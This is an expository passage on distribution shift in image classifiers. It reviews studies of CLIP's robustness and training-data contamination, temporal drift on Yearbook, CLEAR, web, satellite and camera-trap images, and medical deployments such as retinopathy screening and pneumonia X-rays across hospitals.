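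This difference suggests that the content of the extra images matters more than their number. Large web collections include paintings, cartoons and toys, which should help with the renditions in ImageNet-R but do little for the ordinary photographs in ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their models differed in other ways.

### The same images with and without captions

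Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested the effect of language by training models on the same images with either captions or class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, and they traced 463,622 of the training images back to their Flickr pages to recover the titles, descriptions and tags. This text includes the name of the correct class for 94% of the images. They trained one ResNet-50 to match images with their text, as CLIP does, and another as an ordinary classifier.

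The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most of the shifted datasets, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model got 31.5% on ImageNet, 24.0% on ImageNetV2 and 2.7% on ImageNet Sketch. It recognised so few sketches that a modest benefit from captions would be hard to detect on that dataset, though it would be easier to detect on ImageNetV2.

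Half a million captions might also be too few to teach a model much about language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This made the model more accurate but no more robust relative to its accuracy.

They then did the reverse, keeping a varied collection of images and removing the language model. The collection, YFCC-15M, holds 14.8 million captioned Flickr images, and CLIP models trained on it show effective robustness. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose captions matched exactly one class, and used those matches as labels to fine-tune the network as an ordinary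 classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted datasets, while a CLIP model trained on the full collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. The experiment shows that robustness doesn't need a language model, but it doesn't rule out a role for text, because the labels came from captions.

Two smaller experiments ruled out other parts of CLIP's method as the source of its robustness. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of phrases and class names with a trained CLIP model. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses can have the same effect. Several methods that train on matched pairs of images, without text, gave little or no effective robustness when the images came from ImageNet.

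Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that language helps indirectly. Captions already exist for hundreds of millions of web images, so developers can train on varied pictures without paying for labels. Both collections in these experiments came largely or entirely from Flickr, which suggests that how the images were selected matters more than which website they came from. ImageNet's makers searched for particular objects and kept the pictures that workers agreed on, whereas YFCC-15M includes whatever people uploaded with an English title or description.

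Later experiments suggest that language supervision may contribute somewhat more to robustness than earlier ones indicated. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on mixtures of photographs and artwork. Both became more robust as the mixture grew more varied, but CLIP remained more robust than the classifiers, perhaps because its captions carried more information than class labels.

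In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images without text, on the same data until they had similar ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's vectors reflected object categories and written words, while DINO's responded more to colour and style. A representation less sensitive to style should help with sketches, but this is a guess, because Liu and colleagues tested the models' practical value on questions about images.

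Crabbé and colleagues also found that CLIP models trained on the captioned ImageNet images represented many distinct concepts, as robust CLIP models do, but showed no effective robustness. Language seems to have enriched what the models learned without making them robust. In many of the robust models, but none of the non-robust ones, a few numbers in the image vector were far larger than the rest, often by several orders of magnitude. These outliers disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the robust models on ImageNet, but some robustness remained, so a model without them isn't necessarily fragile.

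### Removing the closest matches to the test images

If the training images matter most, CLIP may do well simply because some of them closely resemble the test images. The original CLIP's training images are not public, so researchers usually study this with LAION-400M, an open collection of web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet Sketch images have near-copies in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-copies and 35% of those with no close match.

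Sketches with near-copies online may simply be easier, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the similar images and retrained the model. They measured the similarity s(t, x) between a test image t and a training image x as the cosine similarity of the vectors that an existing CLIP model gives them. For each test image tᵢ, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

sᵢ = max s(tᵢ, x) over all ImageNet training images x,

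and deleted every web image whose similarity to tᵢ was greater than sᵢ. After this pruning, no sketch in the test had a closer match in the web data than in ImageNet.

The original training set combined a deduplicated version of LAION with ImageNet's training images, 201 million images in all. Pruning for ImageNet Sketch removed 8.3 million of them, about 4%. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 68%. An ordinary ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to classify only about 14% of the sketches correctly. Similar pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%.

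Near-copies therefore explain only a few points of CLIP's lead. However, removing them leaves many drawings in the training set. If the test contains a sketch of a banana, the procedure deletes very similar sketches but may keep a cartoon banana or a sketch of a pear. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether a model could learn to recognise a sketched dog from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

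### Training on photographs alone

In a second study from the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the drawings altogether. They distinguish copies of test images from what they call domain contamination, the presence of other training images in the same style as the test. They estimated that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images in the most heavily pruned dataset from 2023, or about 12 million, were still renditions.

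To find renditions among 200 million images, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise style instead of content. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly according to texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, even with a watermark or a fake background. Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand counted as ambiguous. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original on 93% of them.

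The classifiers learned from 13,000 of these labels. The researchers wanted clean datasets more than complete ones, so they set a confidence threshold at which 98% of the accepted held-out images had the right label (98% precision). At that threshold, the classifier for natural images found only about 41% of the natural images. The resulting datasets were LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Nearly two thirds of the collection went into neither.

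The test datasets also needed cleaning. The researchers checked 1,000 ImageNet-R images by hand and found that 859 were clearly renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. They applied the same classifiers to each test dataset and kept only the images of the intended kind.

Finally, they trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. One set contained only natural images. In two others, renditions replaced some of the natural images, 13 million in one and 16 million in the other. The last was a random sample of the web data.

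| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on cleaned natural tests (%) | Accuracy on cleaned rendition tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The natural column averages five datasets and the rendition column seven, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. The model trained without renditions was slightly better on natural images than the model trained on the random sample, but it classified fewer than half as many renditions correctly. The gap persisted as training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, with the natural-only model's accuracy on most rendition tests about 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equally large random sample.

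This is strong evidence that the drawings in CLIP's training data explain much of its success on drawings. The classifiers made some mistakes, but any renditions left in LAION-Natural would have helped the natural-only model and made the gap look smaller. A more serious weakness is that the experiment did not control which objects appeared in each set. If web images of some objects are mostly drawings, removing the drawings also removes examples of those objects. That probably isn't the main cause of the gap, because accuracy on natural images would then have fallen too.

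The role of the ambiguous images is less clear. By the researchers' estimates, the random sample contained only 4.5 to 8 million renditions, yet it did nearly as well on the rendition tests as the set with 13 million. Drawings that appear inside photographs, collages and similar images may have made up the difference, or a few million renditions may provide most of the benefit.

Averaged over three other shifts (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A), the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full web mixture. Drawings in the training data therefore can't explain why CLIP does better on objects photographed from odd angles. LAION-Natural may contain many photographs like those in ObjectNet, but this study did not remove them, and it is hard to see how to define "unusual viewpoint" precisely enough to do so.

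The researchers also looked for the best ratio of renditions to natural images, but the paper reports it inconsistently. The main text gives a range of 1:3 to 1:1, while a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1. Developers should be cautious about relying on either range, especially since the best ratio also depends on how much accuracy on drawings matters for their product.

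*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet. Domain contamination would explain this if the fine-tuning overwrote what CLIP had learned from similar web images. But the effect that CLIP's developers found with a linear classifier could explain it equally well, so this result is weaker evidence for domain contamination than LAION-Natural.

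### General features or familiar styles

Varied training data could help by teaching a model features that work even on kinds of pictures it has never encountered, or simply by including the kinds of pictures in the test. In the second case, drawings in web data fall within the support of the training distribution, so a test on sketches no longer measures generalisation beyond that support.

CLIP scored 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, where random guessing would score about 10%. This suggests it could apply much of what it had learned, probably from the digitally rendered text common in its training data, to an unfamiliar style. A simple linear method scored higher after training on MNIST's own labelled digits, which suggests that familiar examples help a lot rather than that CLIP had learned little.

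Training on natural images also helps somewhat with renditions. The model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% on renditions, far above chance for tests with 200 to 1,000 classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer training renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images.

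Kempf and colleagues measured the two effects separately, using smaller models and a more controlled mixture. They started with captioned photographs and added artwork from DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same 345 classes as clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. They used some classes only for testing on sketches. The researchers could vary the training pictures, for example by giving a model photographs and paintings of an object but no sketches of it.

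| Artwork added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, about 43% of the total gain of 24.8 points. The training data still contained no sketches, so the model learned something general from the variety. Sketches of unrelated objects added nearly 7 points more, and the rest of the gain required sketches of the test classes. These proportions come from training sets of roughly 0.5 million to 10 million images and may differ for a model trained on hundreds of millions.

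The drop in the third row is surprising because that model was trained on more sketches than the one above it. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. If every training sketch belongs to a certain group of classes, a model can learn to assign any sketch to that group, which is wrong for every sketch in the test. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects outside the model's classes, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. If the developers of the upload app collected drawings of fruit but not of vehicles, their classifier might similarly become more likely to label a drawing of a bus as a fruit.

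These results also help reconcile the two studies by Mayilvahanan's group. Pruning near-copies left sketches of many other objects in the training data, and a model can apply some of what it learns from them to a new object. Removing every rendition left no such images to learn from. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP's success with combinations of concepts absent from its training data depends on how often each concept occurs there. A web-trained model may therefore recognise a sketched banana much more reliably than a sketch of something rare, even if its training data included no sketches of either.

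Some styles are too different for this to work. When Kempf and colleagues trained a model on doodles of some classes, it correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of the others, which it had learned from photographs, paintings and sketches. Captions that mentioned the style didn't cause the low score, which was even lower, at 0.7%, when the captions named only the object. The network's processing of doodles had less in common with its processing of other styles. The model had apparently learned to handle doodles as a separate problem, so its knowledge of the other classes didn't carry over to doodles.

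### The choice of reference dataset

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with its accuracy on ImageNet, where models trained on ImageNet have an advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 2.67% of ImageNet's test images in its training set, but of only 0.14% in LAION-400M. More generally, ImageNet's test images come from the same source as its training images and went through the same selection. CLIP doesn't have this advantage, so its ImageNet accuracy already partly measures its accuracy on shifted images. When every test set differs somewhat from a model's training data, the model will lose less accuracy from one test set to another.

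According to Crabbé and colleagues, Shi and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding images from YFCC-15M as a second reference. With both references, no model in the study, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Much of the apparent difference in robustness may therefore come from which kinds of images each model was trained on, though CLIP's accuracy on sketches is unchanged.

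The developers of the upload app can only add training images of kinds that already exist. They could add drawings of bananas before any schools sign up, preferably along with drawings of everything else on the list, but they can't add images of a kettle that nobody has designed yet.

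## Accuracy on photographs sorted by date

To measure what new kettles and other changes cost, researchers sort images by date, train a classifier on those from before a cutoff and test it on later ones. They set out the results in a temporal drift matrix, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. Here is an invented matrix for the upload app, in which each model trains on all images up to its cutoff:

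| Trained on images up to | Accuracy on 2023 images (%) | Accuracy on 2024 images (%) | Accuracy on 2025 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| 2024 | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| 2025 | 90 | 91 | 92 |

The diagonal (90, 91, 92) gives each model's accuracy on held-out images from the last period in its training data. The cells to the right of the diagonal give its accuracy on images from later periods. A common summary is the decay, which is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the cells to its right. Here it is 91 − (84 + 78 + 87)/3, or 8 percentage points.

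Each row shows one model's accuracy as it ages, but the test images change from cell to cell and may become easier or harder. Each column compares models of different ages on the same test images. On the 2025 images, the 2023 model scores 14 points lower than the 2025 model, but only 12 points lower than it did on the 2023 images. Part of the 14-point gap may come from the 2025 model's larger training set, so comparing models within a column doesn't isolate the effect of age either.

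### A century of yearbook portraits

The longest dated collection is Yearbook, which holds 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, labelled by sex. In a study from July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti built drift matrices with 104 yearly periods for 21 models, averaging each matrix over five training runs. Twelve of the models were trained on the portraits alone. They were small, medium and large versions of a CNN, a ResNet, a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, which is a simple network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The other nine were encoders already trained on other images, such as CLIP's image network. The researchers froze the encoders' parameters and fitted a linear classifier to their output.

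| Model | Own period (%) | Later years (%) | Decay (points) | Decay as a share of accuracy above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Simple network, medium | 85.7 | 73.0 | 12.7 | 36% |
| Simple network, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

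The CNNs and ResNets were the most accurate on photographs from the period they were trained on, but lost the most accuracy on later photographs. The small simple network lost the least, and the nine frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the cues that best separate the sexes within a period become outdated fastest. A CNN relies on such cues, which are small local details that lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Coarser features separate the sexes less well but stay useful longer. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the predictions most. When they extended a CNN's training data from 1950 to 1970, the important pixels shrank from a scatter over the cheeks and mouth to two spots at the eyes. In a simple network, the important pixels covered the whole frame, including the background. Such maps show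 where a network is sensitive but not what it detects there, and the researchers call their analysis descriptive rather than mechanistic.

They also warn that the families differ in size and that the smallest simple network, CNN and ResNet decay less than their larger versions. This is a serious problem for the explanation. The medium simple network has no more built-in spatial structure than the small one, yet it lost 12.7 points. The smallest CNN, which was about as accurate on photographs from its own period, lost slightly less (12.3). Decay seems to follow accuracy more closely than architecture.

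Part of that link is arithmetic, because the two sexes are about equally common in the portraits and guessing scores about 50%. A model with 69% accuracy can drop only 19 points before it is no better than guessing, while one with 93% can drop 43. As a share of accuracy above 50%, the large CNN lost slightly less than the small simple network, and DINOv3 lost the most of the models in the table. Holzinger and Colletti advise developers to consider how long a model must last between updates as well as its held-out score. On these averages, however, the CNN with the highest held-out score was also the most accurate on later years.

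The averages also weight early cutoffs heavily, because a model trained up to 1920 is tested on many more future years than one trained up to 2000. The earlier half of the cutoffs supplies about three quarters of the pairings of a cutoff with a future test year, and the earliest models had very few portraits to learn from. Models trained on 1905 alone scored 45% to 51% on later years, probably because they had hardly learned the task. When accuracy is plotted against the gap between training and test year, every model is near 50% at the largest gaps. But only the earliest cutoffs can produce gaps of close to a century, so that end of the curve is weak evidence of how a well-trained model's accuracy changes over time.

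Results for single cutoffs differ considerably from the averages. With training data up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on later years, more than the CNNs (16.7) or the simple networks (12.4). With training data up to 1978, all five families scored 1.4 to 5.9 points higher on later years than on 1978. The accuracy of frozen encoders is therefore not always steady, even within this dataset.

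### Harder images or an outdated model

Accuracy can rise after 1978 only if later portraits are easier in some way. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) found a similar irregularity in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of dated datasets. Their models, trained on portraits from 1930 to about 1970, did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later portraits were further from the training data. An ordinarily trained network scored 98.0% on held-out portraits from the training years, 79.5% on later years and 63.1% in the worst later year.

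Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, try to separate the difficulty of the images from the age of the model. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a model trained at time t on images from time τ, they compute

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

which compares the old model with one trained on data from the test period itself. In the upload app's matrix, the 2023 model's ratio on 2025 images is 78/92, or 0.85.

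One of the researchers' models, trained on portraits from around 1970, scored about 99% on portraits from its own period and 77% on those from the years that followed. The second score was about 90% of what models trained on those later years achieved, so the newer models must have scored about 86% (77/0.90). By this measure, about 13 of the 22 lost points came from the later portraits being harder to classify and 9 from the model being outdated. The researchers' plots also show that the features of men's and women's portraits overlap more after the mid-1960s.

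The split is approximate, because A(τ, τ) is the accuracy a particular method achieved with the data available at the time, not the best possible accuracy. A year with few portraits could therefore look harder than it is. Older models sometimes beat newer ones, and the researchers then cap the ratio at 1.

The measured loss in accuracy also depends greatly on the choice of 1970 as the cutoff. Iovine and colleagues found that, across cutoffs from 1930 onwards, models with ordinary training averaged 94.7% accuracy on their own year and 91.8% on the years that followed. The average loss was about 3 points, compared with 18.5 for the single split at 1970.

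### Are changing hairstyles covariate or concept shift?

A change in hairstyles is covariate shift if each image contains enough information to determine its label, since a girl's portrait has the same correct label whatever the fashion. But the classifiers receive Yearbook portraits at 32 × 32 pixels, and some of these are probably ambiguous, so the change may not be purely covariate shift.

Suppose that 50% of girls and 1% of boys have hair over their ears in 1955, and that 80% of girls and 40% of boys do in 1975. If there are as many girls as boys, and a portrait is so blurred that it shows only hair over the ears, the probability that the subject is a girl falls from 98% in 1955 to 67% in 1975. This is concept shift, because the label probabilities for the same image have changed.

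A classifier that relies mostly on hair has a similar problem, even when the portraits are sharp. The relation between hair and sex has changed, although nobody looking at the whole face would change a label. The change therefore counts as covariate shift if x means the full portrait, but as concept shift if x means only the features that the classifier uses. Iovine and colleagues describe the drift in Yearbook as mainly a change in p(x), while Holzinger and Colletti find it consistent with both kinds of shift.

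The distinction affects how useful the old portraits are. If only the mix of portraits has changed, the old labels are still valid, and a network that can use the whole face can still learn from the old portraits. But a network that uses only hair would learn from them to associate long hair with girls.

### Everyday objects and web images

Sex is an unusual label because people's appearance changes over time while the two classes stay the same. In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) studied objects and activities. They sorted 7.8 million Flickr images uploaded from 2004 to 2014 by date and divided them into 11 equal groups, each covering very roughly a year. They chose ten subjects that change over time, including computers, cameras, buses, dresses and cosplay. For each subject, CLIP selected the best-matching 0.1% of the images in each group, and at least three crowd workers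 checked each selected image. With an added background class, this produced 300 labelled images per class in each of the ten later groups. The researchers used the earliest group, which they left unlabelled, to pretrain a network.

A linear classifier trained on that network's features from the first labelled group scored 90% on held-out images from the same group and 82% on the last group, so its error rate nearly doubled over most of a decade. Accuracy fell much less from one group to the next. Across nine training methods, classifiers with pretrained features lost 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and ResNets trained from scratch lost 1.7 to 2.8.

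Pretraining seems to make the classifiers more stable, but mainly because they make fewer errors to begin with. The number of errors grew from one group to the next by about 10% on average with pretrained features and by about 8% without them.

Lin and colleagues picked subjects that were likely to change, so their figures probably overstate the drift for an average class. In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) covered all of ImageNet's classes. They added dates to 12.7 billion captioned web images from 2014 to 2022 and built a test set from images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data ended in 2020, with openly available models trained on data up to 2022.

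The older models showed an average drop of only about 1% across all classes. The drop was larger for motor vehicles, at about 4% according to the paper's main text and about 7% according to its appendix. This supports the decision in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to avoid newer photographs because cars and phones had changed.

When matching images from 2021 and 2022 with their captions, the older models scored about 8% lower than the newer ones, and the gap widened when the captions mentioned Covid-19. There was hardly any gap on images from Flickr. Much of the drift on the web may therefore consist of new subjects, which a test with a fixed class list mostly leaves out. But some new subjects do appear in old classes, as when images in ImageNet's "mask" class shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones.

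Standard test sets did not reveal the problem. On ImageNet and its shifted versions, OpenAI's models appeared slightly more robust than the newer ones.

Garg and colleagues also trained their own models on data up to each year from 2016 to 2022. In their largest experiment, models that kept training on all the data so far averaged 56.7% accuracy on images from their final training year and 54.3% on later ones. For motor vehicles, the figures were 67.4% and 63.8%. The same models scored highest on images from before their final year, with 58.5% overall and 70.2% on vehicles.

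Older web images may be easier to classify. The researchers noticed that objects were often centred on a white background in earlier years and more often in natural surroundings later. As with the yearbook portraits, some of the loss in accuracy on later images probably comes from this change in the images rather than from the age of the model.

### Satellite images and camera traps

Yearbook and CLEAR reflect changes in what people wear and buy. Satellite images change because people build and farm, and because the atmosphere and the sensors vary. Yao and colleagues took FMoW, a collection of satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, from the earlier WILDS benchmark. They trained on images from 2002 to 2015. Accuracy was 58.1% on held-out images from those years and 54.1% on images from 2016 and 2017.

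Accuracy fell abruptly between the two test years. It averaged 54.1% across them and was 46.0% in the worse one, so it must have been near 62% in the other, higher than in the training years. The better year was 2016, since accuracy was higher closer to the training data. Land use seems unlikely to have changed enough in one year to lower accuracy by 16 points. A change in the sensors or in which places the images covered is a more plausible explanation, although the benchmark doesn't establish the cause.

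Iovine and colleagues used the same images to estimate how long a model remains usable. A network that they updated year by year averaged 32.5% accuracy on its own year and 27.1% on the following years. They counted a model as usable while its accuracy stayed above 60% of that of a model trained on the test year, or roughly 20% accuracy. By that standard, the network remained usable for an average of 5.1 years after its last update, though they followed each model for at most six years. A stricter standard would shorten the usable period.

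Grouping photographs by year hides seasonal changes, which matter a great deal for outdoor cameras. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, for at least six months each and divided the images into periods of about 30 days. Plants, light and weather changed the background, and the mix of species changed too. At one camera, on average about 39% of the images in one period would have to show a different species to match the mix in the next, compared with about 6% at another camera.

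Without further training, BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images and names of living things, scored above 90% at 161 cameras but only 50% to 80% at 162 others. These scores give every species equal weight, so a common animal can't dominate the result.

At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, the model was trained on the periods up to a certain point and tested on all later ones. Without any local training it scored 76.2%. After training on the first quarter of the periods it scored 73.1%, after half 77.8%, and after three quarters 82.7%. A quarter of a long deployment may cover only one or two seasons, which could explain why a little local training made the model slightly worse. The comparison is rough because models trained on more periods were tested on fewer, different ones.

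In another comparison by Jeon and colleagues at 20 cameras, models trained on all earlier periods scored 82.2% on the next one, while models trained on images from every period scored 90.4%. Time explains some of this 8-point difference, but the rest could come from having more training images, especially of rare species. At many cameras, the two least common species together had only a few dozen images.

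### Where accuracy falls quickly and where it doesn't

The studies use different tasks and lengths of time, so their results don't give one rate of decay for image classifiers.

| Images and study | Time from training to test | Own period (%) | Later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, one cutoff around 1970 (Yao and colleagues) | Up to about 43 years | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Yearbook, average over cutoffs (Iovine and colleagues) | The years after each cutoff | 94.7 | 91.8 |
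| Satellite images (Yao and colleagues) | 1 to 2 years | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Ten changing subjects (Lin and colleagues) | Most of a decade | 90 | 82 |
| Web images, all ImageNet classes (Garg and colleagues) | Up to 6 years | 56.7 | 54.3 |
| Web images, motor vehicles (Garg and colleagues) | Up to 6 years | 67.4 | 63.8 |

The number of years since the training data was collected poorly predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses. The satellite classifiers lost about 4 points within two years, while models tested on web images lost less over a longer period. On Yearbook, accuracy depended more on the cutoff date than on the time since the cutoff, and photographs from some later decades were easier to classify than those from earlier ones. At a camera trap, accuracy can change within months, and part of the change may reverse when a season returns.

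The subject of the images is a better guide. Vehicles changed more than the average ImageNet class, probably because manufacturers keep redesigning them, whereas a banana looks the same in 2022 as in 2014. An app that names fruit would therefore probably need less attention than one that names phones. The evidence for any particular network design is weaker. Pretrained features reduced the number of percentage points of accuracy lost on CLEAR, but gave frozen encoders no advantage on Yearbook after 1944.

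### Archives and live images

The collections also differ from the images a deployed classifier receives, and researchers often selected them in ways that affect the result. Yao and colleagues included a dataset only if accuracy dropped substantially over time, so their results can't show how common such drops are. Jeon and colleagues kept only images with a single species and a confident animal detection, and set aside species with fewer than ten images in a period. A ranger using a camera trap also gets blurred, crowded and nearly empty pictures, and may care most about the rare species.

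An image's recorded date can also differ from the date it was taken. CLEAR sorts images by upload date, so a photograph taken in 1995 can appear in the group for 2010. TiC-CLIP uses the date when a web crawler first found each image. Garg and colleagues compared these dates with the true upload dates for 10,000 Flickr images and found that they followed the same trend, with some noise. These errors mix old and new images, which probably makes drift look smaller than it is.

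A more serious difficulty is that the sampling can change along with the world. If different schools supply the yearbooks in each decade, the portraits will change even if fashions do not. New satellites can also change the pictures of unchanged fields. The drift matrix shows only the combined effect, and separating the two requires information about how the images were collected.

Automatic filters can also hide change over time. Garg and colleagues found that a filter that uses an existing CLIP model to choose good training images kept a larger share of old images than of new ones. Models trained on the filtered data scored about 6 points higher on standard test sets but more than 5 points lower at matching dated images with their captions. CLIP also chose the candidate pictures for CLEAR, so that benchmark may leave out some of the more unusual new cameras and dresses and understate how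 much cameras and dresses changed.

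## Records of image classifiers in use

Medicine has the best records of how image classifiers perform on the pictures users give them, because hospitals store their images and often learn the correct diagnosis later. In most of these cases, researchers tested a classifier on live or stored images without letting it influence care. This makes accuracy easier to measure but leaves the effect on patients unknown.

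### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tested a classifier in 11 clinics there. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the classifier screened the photographs for signs of disease. It could return a result in 10 minutes, while a specialist's reading could take up to 10 weeks.

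For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the clinics at work and interviewed the nurses. The developers had trained the classifier on high-quality scans and set it to reject photographs below a certain quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, as MIT Technology Review reported in April 2020.

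The poor light caused covariate shift because it changed the photographs but not whether the retinas in them were diseased. The resulting problem was missing answers, which an accuracy score usually leaves out. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the classifier was 90% accurate in the laboratory. If it was equally accurate on the photographs it accepted in use, and it rejected 20% of all photographs, then out of 100 photographs 72 would get a correct answer, 8 a wrong one and 20 none. A lower quality threshold would have produced more answers, but probably a larger share of wrong ones.

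Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics worked and did not measure how often the diagnoses were right. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger Thai study, measured accuracy in 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image as a safeguard. It reports that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the local specialists. The system's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it caught, was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was nearly the same for both.

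This system's diagnoses were good in live use, but many patients could not get one from their first photograph. The common claim that it failed outside the laboratory is therefore only partly right. Even in the larger study, 31.5% of patients received a referral, including people with unreadable photographs as well as people with disease.

Poor photographs were also a problem in the United States. A Temple University study compared nine primary care settings with two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. The Hospitalist reports that 42.5% of the primary care photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in the eye clinics, although every camera operator had received training. Some of the pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. More-than-mild retinopathy was also less common in primary care, affecting 13% of patients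 compared with 24% in the eye clinics. A classifier tuned on eye-clinic patients and then used in primary care would therefore be subject to label shift as well as worse photographs.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well classifiers perform on images from hospitals they weren't trained on. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

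Accuracy was measured by the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC reflects only how the classifier ranks the images, so it doesn't depend on the score at which a doctor decides to act.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
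|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The networks did worse on outside images in all five comparisons, and the loss was statistically significant in three. It was not significant for the NIH and Mount Sinai networks on the Indiana images. But only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807. That range is consistent with anything from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.06, so these two results are weak evidence that accuracy did not fall.

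A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is misleading because pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, regardless of what the image shows, has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

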